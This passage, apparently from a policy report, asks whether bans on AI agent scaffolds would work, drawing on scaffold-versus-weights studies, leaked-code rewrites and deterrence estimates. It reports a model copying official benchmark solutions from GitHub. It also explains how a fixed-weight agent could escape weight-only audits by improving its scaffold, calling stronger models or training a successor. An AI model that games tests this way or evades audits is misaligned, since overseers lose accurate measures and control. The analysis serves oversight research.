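The fourth rewrite, NanoClaw, runs its agents in containers for security, and its developers expect users to copy and change the code. By 26 March it had 8,778 forks. The four rewrites together had about 22,600, and OpenClaw had 65,718. Many forks are probably unmodified copies, and OSSInsight says people may have made some of them while following tutorials. Still, an agency trying to keep a list of forbidden variants would have had many repositories to check after only eight weeks.

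None of the four had reproduced OpenClaw's ecosystem, which OSSInsight describes as more than 800 skills, more than 50 connections to chat apps and other channels, and a memory system proven in use. This was partly by choice, because their developers wanted small assistants, but the line counts therefore compare programs that do different amounts of work. Developers can close some of the gap with time, since they can write each connection from public documentation, and by June PicoClaw could connect to at least 19 messaging platforms. The skills would take longer to replace because many users contributed them over time.

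### What the rewriters had to start with

In both cases the people rewriting the code could read the original. OpenClaw's code was public, and the Claw Code developers went through Claude Code's source folder by folder to find out what their port lacked. Having the source helps a coding model a lot. The model could learn from the leaked files which tools exist, how they behave and how the program handles failures, so it didn't have to work these out itself.

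Skilled people also directed the work, and a person who types one request into a coding assistant does not have this kind of help. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Claw Code's README, Jin had used 25 billion Claude Code tokens in the previous year. The teams behind the OpenClaw rewrites included a university lab and a hardware manufacturer, and nanobot, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw had each attracted about 200 contributors by late March.

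Nobody measured the quality of the rewrites, since stars only show how much attention a project gets. ZeroClaw's figures for memory use and start-up time come from its own developers, and OSSInsight found one of the comparisons with OpenClaw hard to believe. A fair test would run the original and the rewrite with the same model on the same unfamiliar tasks, which would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars at the prices given earlier. The closest available evidence is Vals AI's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code. If a minimal agent can match Claude Code on short bug fixes, an incomplete port might also do nearly as well as the original on them, though it might do worse on longer jobs.

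Neither program is a self-modifying agent that has been through many rounds of testing. The rewriters did not have to reconstruct an archive or replace a private evaluator, so these cases do not show whether a model could recover what such an agent had accumulated.

The rewrites also make later tests harder to interpret. Claude Code's source, Claw Code and the four OpenClaw alternatives have been on public sites, so a model trained on public code after March 2026 may partly recall them when it writes a scaffold from a one-line request.

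### Rebuilding from a description

In a harder test, the model gets a description of what the program does but not its code. Such a description can leave out parts of how the program works. Chimera's *claw-code* describes badger, a replica of Claw Code from Chimera, a project that imitates several existing agents. Badger's developers drew on Claw Code's READMEs, which list the tools, the commands and the program's main parts. The READMEs omit the system prompt and don't explain how compaction works or when the loop stops.

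Chimera's developers filled those gaps with their own decisions. Badger stops after 25 steps. If an optional setting is on and the record contains signs of failure, such as a failed test, badger clears the conversation and retries with a prompt that names the failure, up to twice by default. Its system prompt is three sentences long. It has counterparts for most of Claw Code's tools, but not for searching the web, editing notebooks or looking up tools.

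The result does the same general job, but Chimera made up how it behaves in difficult situations. Chimera doesn't say how much of badger a model wrote, so this is evidence about what descriptions leave out more than about what models can do. But a model working from the same READMEs would face the same gaps and have to fill them from general knowledge. Testing would be needed to tell whether the new choices were better or worse than the old ones.

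Research papers are much fuller descriptions. OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce research from them. An agent received one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and had to write the code from scratch and run the experiments, without using the researchers' released code. The benchmark divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, well ahead of the best model.

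Those scores are out of date, since newer models far outperform Claude 3.5 Sonnet at programming. PaperBench was also harder in one respect than rebuilding a scaffold, because much of the credit depended on running experiments and getting matching results. The design of the test is still useful, though. A researcher could give a model the paper on ELITE without its code, have the model build the system, and compare the resulting agent with the original on tasks new to both, which would directly measure any performance lost in the rebuild.

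### The evidence for each route

The leak shows that a takedown does little to stop plain copying once files have spread. GitHub disabled 97 repositories within a day or so, but at least one developer still had the source on disk.

The evidence is strongest for translating an existing scaffold. With the original code to read, a few skilled people and their agents produced a working core in days, and PicoClaw's first release reportedly took one day. The parts that take longer were shallow or missing in Claw Code after four days. Translation requires someone to still have the original files, so a ban would obstruct it far more if it came before publication than after.

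When a model rebuilds a scaffold from a description, the quality of the description probably matters as much as the model. A list of features lets the model reproduce those features, while a paper with equations and prompts should let it reproduce much more. PaperBench's scores are too old to set an upper limit on what current models can do with such a paper.

The popular version of the futility argument relies on models being able to write an equivalent scaffold from general knowledge, and neither case tests this. A model can almost certainly write a basic loop on request, since such loops are short. But whether the same request would produce a scaffold as good as one a team has refined for a year depends on how much those refinements add to the capabilities already in the model's weights.

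## How much capability comes from the scaffold and how much from the weights

Two studies that ran many models in several scaffolds seem to give opposite answers, but both can be right because they measured different things. In a 2026 post titled *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude that scaffolds explain more of the differences between agents than models do. That would cast doubt on the third step of the futility argument, that most capability comes from the weights. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the Exgentic study by Bandel and colleagues reached the reverse conclusion, at least for closed-source models, which would support that step.

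### Accuracy at a price and accuracy alone

Gundlach and colleagues used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and other areas. HAL typically runs a model both in a generalist scaffold and in a specialist one designed for the benchmark.

They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost alone:

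logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + b × log(cost)

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The formula explained about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then added a separate term for either each model or each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the prediction more. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of a generalist one at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this saving with roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year.

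The cost term affects how much capability the formula attributes to the scaffold and how much to the model. Suppose b is 0.5 for every tenfold increase in cost, and one model solves half the tasks in each of two scaffolds but costs $10 to run in one and $1,000 in the other. The scaffolds are equal in accuracy, but the formula predicts that the $1,000 run will score 1.0 higher on the logit scale, which means 73% when the $10 run scores 50%. Because both runs use the same model, the formula attributes the shortfall to the scaffold. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so the formula also attributes part of their advantage to cost rather than to the model terms.

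The selection of scaffolds biases the results in the same direction. Most scaffolds in HAL ran on only one benchmark, so a specialist scaffold's term can reflect how well it suits that benchmark, while each model has a single term across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted. They add that their results depend on the baseline, HAL's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. If the baseline had allowed no tool calls, many of the other scaffolds would have looked "comparatively amazing".

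Exgentic removed some of these differences by connecting the original agent programs to each benchmark without customizing how they solved its tasks. Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks. In the closed-source comparison, the model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the architecture did, though the architecture still mattered for any given model.

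The share of variation attributed to scaffolds or models also depends on which ones a researcher tests. Testing five competent scaffolds with a mix of weak and strong models will make the models look decisive, while testing similar leading models in good and bad scaffolds will make the scaffolds look decisive. Neither study could sample from all the scaffolds people might build. For a ban, the relevant comparison is narrower, between a banned scaffold and whatever someone could write to replace it.

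Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL's data without the cost term. They split the variation in success across 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks among models, scaffolds, tasks and the combinations of these. The probability that models accounted for more of the variation overall than scaffolds was about 50%. The scaffolds' lead therefore disappeared when cost was left out, although the two analyses also differ in other ways.

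Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which particular tasks they help to solve. An agent moved to a new scaffold may therefore keep its total score while solving a different set of tasks. They also measured how well a ranking of models in one scaffold predicts the ranking in another. With a large number of tasks, their measure approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA)

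where σ²_M is the variance of the models' lasting differences and σ²_MA is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. A value near 1 means that the better model stays better whatever scaffold it runs in. The estimates ran from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the first of these is very uncertain.

The high figure for CORE-Bench Hard seems to conflict with a result from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the ranking of models in Claude Code tended to be the reverse of their ranking in the benchmark's own scaffold. The results probably differ because the Claude Code runs used Claude models, so the reversal involves a few models of similar ability, whereas Hardy and colleagues' estimate covers all the models.

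### One model in several scaffolds

A cleaner test holds the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the scaffold. One such test uses SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which Ren and colleagues evolved their agents. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues report that OpenAI had estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. They reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480, mostly because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned or the grading software was faulty.

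They also cut off the agents' internet access. Before that, a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. On the old version, a scaffold with web access could have seemed to make a model more skilful when it only helped the model find the answers.

Dan and colleagues then ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks. Each model ran in the bare mini-SWE-agent, and also in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

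| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% | |

The model accounted for 2.65% of the variation in results and the scaffold for 0.29%, a ratio of about nine to one. Both percentages are small because most of the variation in single pass-or-fail results comes from chance and from some tasks being harder than others. The averages in the table are easier to interpret, and differ by up to 8.6 points between models and 3 points between scaffolds.

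When scores are this close to 100%, a better scaffold can raise them only a little. But Dan and colleagues found much the same pattern on 51 hard tasks they picked out. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, but Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. The choice of scaffold could matter a good deal for a weaker model.

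The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026) found a far bigger difference in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by at most eight points between scaffolds, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Switching models changed token use by a factor of at most 1.3.

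That factor of 40 probably overstates the difference in cost. The scaffolds count tokens differently, and OpenCode's total includes text that it resends at each step, which is billed at a discount. With only 50 tasks, the success rates are also imprecise. A scaffold may help with particular kinds of work. On tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 runs, compared with 6 of 16 for each of the others.

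Weaker or older models show larger gaps in accuracy between scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed four more of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold than with another, a difference of 27 points on a very small test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores of 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how much effort testers had put into drawing out the model's abilities, though some of that effort may not have gone into the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained about as much with the same model, but the strong models that Dan and colleagues tested showed no gap close to that size.

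### METR's comparison on long tasks

All of these tasks are fairly short, and a scaffold's memory and planning should matter more on long ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR usually runs models in two scaffolds of its own, and readers have objected that commercial scaffolds must be much better. It tested that objection in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

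METR compared two of its scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Triframe has a model give advice before every step, generates several possible actions, has other copies of the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see whether the differences could be luck, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

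Some weaknesses in the comparison could have held the commercial scaffolds back. Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's agents run alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for that scaffold. The researcher thought this would change the time horizon by no more than a factor of two, which is still a large difference. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary result for Claude Code.

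The test supports the sceptic on one important point, since Claude Code's half-million lines of code did no better than a simple loop when running Opus 4.5 on tasks chosen to be long. The choice of scaffold may still matter, though. In preliminary runs, the Triframe scaffold, which is more elaborate than ReAct, seemed to help GPT-5 and hinder Opus 4.5.

### A gap of 36 points on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent difference between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two scaffolds. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves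 the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points when both use the maximum setting and 80.5 points when both use the low setting. The better scaffold was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 for the run at maximum effort, compared with $26,000 for the other.

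Another comparison mixes up the model and the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new weights account for about 55 points of the increase and the new scaffold for the other 37.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the scaffold matters so much on this benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public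 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the benchmark underrates its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way.

A scaffold that discards part of the conversation does much more harm in puzzle games than in bug fixing. A programming agent leaves much of its progress in the files it edits and can reread them, but what an agent learns about a game's rules exists only in the conversation. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness puts them in a situation they weren't trained for.

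This gap is large, but it would be a poor target for a ban on agent code. OpenAI's servers store the reasoning and do the compaction, and a programmer gets both by using the company's current interface with the right settings. A scaffold can therefore make a large difference to a score and still be easy to replace. This supports the sceptic, because step 4 of the futility argument requires only that rewriting cause little loss, and a rewritten scaffold with the same settings would lose none of this gain.

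### Small models with a fitted scaffold

If a good scaffold can make up for weak weights, someone with a small open-weight model on a home computer would gain the most from it. The strongest evidence that a scaffold can do this is the large gain Liu and colleagues got from a small Qwen model with the Mendel Gödel Machine. Inkling's sensitivity to its scaffold on SWE-bench Pro is also consistent with this.

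ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) gave first place among open-source entries to The Duck, in which a small open-source model plays the games by writing and running Python. The scaffold turns the game state into variables that the model's code can inspect, so each game becomes a programming problem. The prize compared only open-source entries, so the result does not show how close the small model came to a large commercial one.

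A fitted scaffold seems to help a small model most on tasks that someone has recast in a form the model already handles well. For The Duck, a person had to see that a puzzle game could become a Python exercise. A self-modifying agent running on a small model would need to find such an idea itself, and it is less clear whether it could.

### The frozen-weight ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. In this analogy, an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold but never its weights can improve the workshop, which lets the same hands do more but doesn't make them more dexterous.

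Their argument starts with a quality score V between 0 and 1. Let z₀ be the first draft of the work, z_T the draft after T rounds of revision, and η_t the average gain that round t is sure to bring. Then, on average,

V(z_T) ≥ V(z₀) + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

If no draft can score higher than some ceiling B, the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V(z₀)

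The ceiling limits the total gain however many rounds there are, so the gains per round must shrink towards zero. Otherwise, infinitely many of them would be larger than some fixed amount, and their sum would eventually pass any limit. An agent that starts at 50% with a ceiling of 80% can gain only 30 points in total, so at most 30 rounds can add a full point or more.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions about what an agent can achieve with fixed weights. Under M1, rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of results the agent can reach. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check changes it previously had no way to check. Under M2, each set of weights has a ceiling, V*(θ) in this report's notation, which no scaffold the model can construct will exceed. They conclude that the agent must level off at or below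 V*(θ), and that going higher requires new weights or a new architecture.

Suppose an agent starts at 50%, and each round closes half the distance to its current limit. Its scaffold limits it to 65%, but its weights would allow 80% with the best scaffold. After round 3, the agent writes the test script, which raises the scaffold's limit to 80%.

| Round | Current ceiling | Gain (points) | Score afterwards |
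|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 7.5 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 3.8 | 61.3% |
| 3 | 65% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 8.4 | 71.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 4.2 | 75.8% |
| 6 | 80% | 2.1 | 77.9% |

The agent gains almost 15 points in rounds four to six, although someone who saw only the first three rounds would expect less than two more in total. Its weights are the same throughout. This is why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track changes to the scaffold. Leading companies' safety policies mostly call for a new assessment after events in training, so a scaffold that improved between assessments could go unexamined.

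### How much the ceiling limits

The proof is short and sound, and the researchers checked its algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions, and the researchers state that neither M1 nor M2 is a theorem.

M2 is a weaker result than it seems. Every score in this setup is at most 1, so a ceiling always exists. It limits an agent in practice only if that ceiling, V*(θ), is well below 1, and nobody knows how to calculate V*(θ). An estimate of Astra's ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 based on the Standard harness would have been at least 36 points too low.

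The assumptions also leave out time and money. Suppose a scaffold tries every possible short program in turn and runs the tests on each. With unlimited computing power and reliable tests, even a very poor model in that scaffold would solve any task that has a short solution, so its highest possible score would be close to perfect. In practice, the useful measure is the best score at a given budget. The scaffold matters a great deal by that measure, which is why the cost differences that Gundlach and colleagues found are relevant here.

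A scaffold can also contain other models. An agent with fixed weights could send hard questions to a stronger model or, with enough hardware, train a successor and call that. An auditor who checked only the agent's own weights would see no change. M2 could still hold formally if V*(θ) included everything such a scaffold might reach, but the ceiling would then no longer describe the agent's own weights. M2 makes most sense for a scaffold of ordinary tools with no access to stronger models or to training.

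The experiments in the paper don't test M1. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real bugs and scored it by the share of tests that passed. After the first attempt, the average gains were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points with the stronger Claude Sonnet. The gains shrink as the proof requires, but they probably would have anyway, because the agent stopped working on a task once it passed, which left the harder tasks for later rounds. The scaffold also stayed the same throughout.

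Data from real projects doesn't settle the question either. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed fell from one saved change to the next. It fell in a similar pattern in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools existed. People also make big changes first and polish later, so smaller changes later in a session are not evidence that the model has reached the limit of what its weights can do.

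### The experiment nobody has run

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would test M1 directly. A researcher would keep one model and give it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to search the code as well;
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would work on the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researcher would record the gain in each round and the coverage, meaning the share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts. Coverage matters because a better scaffold might help the model solve the same tasks more often or more efficiently, or it might let the model solve tasks it had never solved despite repeated attempts. Only the second would show that the agent can solve a wider range of tasks.

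If M1 is right, coverage should level off at a higher point when a scaffold extends what the agent can reach. That plateau could rise during a run only with the scaffold that lets the agent write its own tools. If coverage were the same with all four scaffolds, M1 would be wrong for them, and checking the weights alone would miss nothing.

Existing results come close to this experiment but don't replace it. The gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE show that rewriting a scaffold can raise scores without changing the weights, but part of the Darwin system's gain came from making several attempts and choosing the best, which is more search and may not have added any new capability. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added modules for combat and for predicting patrol movements.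 This setup resembles the fourth scaffold in the proposed experiment, but ARC Prize reports no score for these runs and did not provide matching runs without the tools.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went. A strong model's process beat those that people had designed in advance, but a medium model's process did worse than them. This is consistent with the weights limiting how well a model can rebuild its own scaffold. It also suggests that small models, which seem to gain the most from a good scaffold, may be the least able to write one.

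### Whether capability resides in the weights

The weights probably set an upper limit on the capability of an agent that has a fixed budget, ordinary tools and no way to call or train another model. But nobody knows where that limit lies, and scaffolds can raise performance a long way before reaching it, so the limit is no reason to think a frozen model is safe.

The claim that capability comes mostly from the weights holds best, among today's agents, for strong models on programming tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored within two points of their best in every scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex on longer work. All the scaffolds in those tests were competent, so the results apply to a rewritten scaffold only if it is competent too. That seems easy to achieve for a strong model on programming work, since ReAct and mini-SWE-agent are both simple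 loops and both were good enough. The claim is much less accurate for weaker models and for tasks where the scaffold controls what the agent remembers.

When a budget is limited, a cheaper scaffold can make an agent more capable. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks on one attempt, and a cheaper scaffold allows five attempts for the price of one. If the attempts were independent and a reliable test could pick out a success, the agent would solve 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 agents based on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, every round included at least one task that none of the agents solved, and more attempts of the same kind would probably not have solved it. Someone who has to switch from an efficient scaffold to a wasteful one therefore loses capability mainly on tasks that the model solves some of the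 time, because the same money buys fewer attempts. On tasks that the model solves nearly every time, or never, the switch mostly just costs more money.

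## Whether a ban that can be got round still reduces risk

A ban on agent code could still reduce risk even if most of what sceptics claim is true. Developers rebuilt the core of Claude Code within days, and on short programming tasks a strong model does about as well in a simple scaffold as in an elaborate one. But the effect of a ban also depends on how many people it would stop and how long it would delay the others.

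A ban would still stop some people who lack the skill to rewrite the code. Jin, who led the rewrite of Claude Code, was an unusually experienced user of coding agents. Someone who only knows how to download a finished program would have to wait for a person like Jin to publish a replacement, which might be poor. The replacement would also need upkeep, because models change and users find faults. A banned project would lose its maintainers, its bug reports and any version that a company runs for customers on its own servers. People who saved a copy would have the files as they stood on the last day. Gundlach and colleagues add that a developer can make a scaffold depend on outside tools available only at AI laboratories or legitimate organisations, which would make copied files much less useful.

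Firms and universities would mostly obey a ban even if they could easily get round it, because they have lawyers, funders and employees who might report them. They also publish much of the work on self-modifying agents. KAUST researchers, for instance, built the Huxley-Gödel Machine and worked on ELITE. If such groups stopped, fewer new methods would be published, and future coding models would have fewer papers and programs to learn from.

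A ban would also mark the conduct as wrong. An engineer whose manager asked for a self-modifying agent would have grounds to refuse, and a colleague who found one running would have someone to report it to.

### A formula for deterrence and delay

Putting numbers on this case makes it testable. Let d be the share of would-be users who give up because of the ban, t the average delay for the rest, and T the period during which the program would have been useful. The share of use that the ban prevents is then

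R = d + (1 − d) × t / T

The first term counts the people who never use the program. The second counts the time that everyone else loses.

This table compares two imaginary programs, a 5,000-line agent loop and a 300,000-line system with its own tools, memory and test records, each useful for a year. The inputs are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

| | 5,000-line loop | 300,000-line system |
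|---|---|---|
| Users deterred (d) | 20% | 60% |
| Delay for the rest (t) | 3 days | 120 days |
| Use prevented over a year (R) | 21% | 73% |

For the loop, the sum is 0.20 + 0.80 × 3/365. The delay adds less than one percentage point, so the case for banning short programs rests almost entirely on deterrence. For the larger system, the delay adds 13 points, and it would add more if the system went out of date sooner. If new models made it obsolete after six months, the same ban would prevent about 86% of its use.

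Under a ban that lists files, t for anyone willing to download a rewrite is the time until the first decent one appears in public. That may be much less time than an average user would need to rewrite the code. A ban on what a program does would let hosting sites remove the rewrite too, and t would then depend on how easily people could find a private copy.

R measures use, and risk may be distributed quite differently. Suppose 90% of the risk comes from determined people who ignore the law and rebuild quickly, in one day for the loop and 60 days for the system. The ban deters none of them and only costs them time, which is 0.3% of the year for the loop and 16% for the system. If the figures in the table describe everyone else, the reduction in risk is

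loop: 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 0.3% ≈ 2%

system: 0.1 × 73% + 0.9 × 16% ≈ 22%

R is a reasonable guide to the risk of accidents by careless users, which would be spread fairly evenly. It is a worse guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, which would probably come from the people whom a ban deters least.

To measure these inputs, researchers could time how long people of varying skill, all using coding models, take to bring a rewritten scaffold up to the original's score on unfamiliar tasks. Surveys and download counts before and after a takedown would give a rough value for d. The sceptic predicts that both d and t/T will be close to zero, and the defender needs at least one to be substantial.

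### What the providers' rules cover

Many people who wanted to rewrite a scaffold would turn to a hosted assistant, so the providers' rules affect both d and t. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity.

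The standards for all users in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbid using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without permission, but they include no rule against AI research or building agents that modify themselves. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with the company's products, with an exception. Both rules concern making new models. Neither seems to apply to an agent that rewrites its scaffold (Σ) around a model its owner already pays for, because the agent doesn't train a model.

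A law against such agents would change this even if the companies kept their current rules, because both already forbid illegal use of their services. Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, a limit on use or the loss of the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also rule out "illicit activities". This could be one of the larger effects of a safety law, though the people who write it might not have it in mind.

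Written rules mostly affect people who read and respect them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding classifiers, automatic checks that flag certain requests, when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One set covered the development of leading language models, including software for the first and largest stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, but that classifiers would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

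At first, users could not see these limits at work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original wording, under which Fable 5 would keep answering a flagged request less effectively instead of handing it to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release, and a day later Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic explained, in a statement Willison reproduces, that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust and take longer to build, while hidden ones can be narrower.

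Anthropic now passes a flagged request to an older model and tells the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the restricted AI work as a "narrow set" of tasks. Its examples all concern training infrastructure or chips and don't include writing agent scaffolds.

A legal duty to refuse self-modifying scaffolds would be much harder to carry out. Anthropic warns users to expect frequent switches to an older model even for routine cybersecurity work, and it doesn't currently recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. Requests to edit an agent's code are probably far more common than requests in either field, and most come from people doing ordinary programming. A classifier would have to tell from the request, and perhaps the files in the folder, whether the agent would run the edited version of itself.

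### How long a refusal by hosted assistants would hold

People can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider checks requests. If the leading companies refused such requests, the delay for a determined person would therefore depend on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averages 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly since the previous October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills, with 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly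 from photographs.

The general figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, raises a different problem. The index tests coding with a command line and a simple loop, but the models were trained in much fuller scaffolds, so it is unknown how large the lag would be if each model ran in its preferred scaffold.

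Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are almost certainly good enough at programming to write the invented 5,000-line loop already, so none of this matters for it. The lag would matter for a system that only the newest closed models could rebuild. If their providers refused to help, someone without a skilled team would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. On Epoch's average, that wait is about as long as the 120 days in the table. People would wait only once for each level of ability, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

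### What a court achieved against DeCSS

Courts have dealt before with a program that was easy to rewrite. Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, and DeCSS, a program that appeared in 1999, removed the encryption. The studios sued several people who had posted DeCSS on websites. In August 2000, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* that posting it violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rule against trafficking in technology that gets round access controls. The court also held that linking to sites that offered DeCSS was a violation, and that the rule was content-neutral, meaning roughly that it restricted what the code did and not the ideas it expressed.

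The defendants had made a version of the futility argument, saying the court could not stop the distribution because so many others were doing the same. The studios replied that other people's wrongdoing was no defence, and the court issued the injunction. Two defendants had settled by then, so the District Court's final judgment bound Eric Corley, his company 2600 Enterprises (the publisher of a hacker magazine) and the people acting for them. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

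Programmers responded by writing much shorter programs that did the same job, printing the code on T-shirts, turning the algorithm into a long poem and encoding a version of it as a prime number. Anyone who wanted to decrypt a DVD could still do it.

The ruling still had an effect, mainly on people with something to lose. It took the program off a well-known site and made it risky for other publishers to post it or link to it. A company that wanted to sell a DVD copier had to expect the same lawsuit. In the formula, d was probably high for businesses, while t was a few minutes for individuals who went looking for the program.

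Agent scaffolds differ from DeCSS in several ways, not all of which favour a ban. A rewritten scaffold may work worse than the one it replaces, whereas every working version of DeCSS opened a disc as well as the original did. This difference favours a ban, as does a scaffold's need for a model. If the model is hosted, its provider can see the requests and close the account, but DeCSS ran on a home computer without anyone's help.

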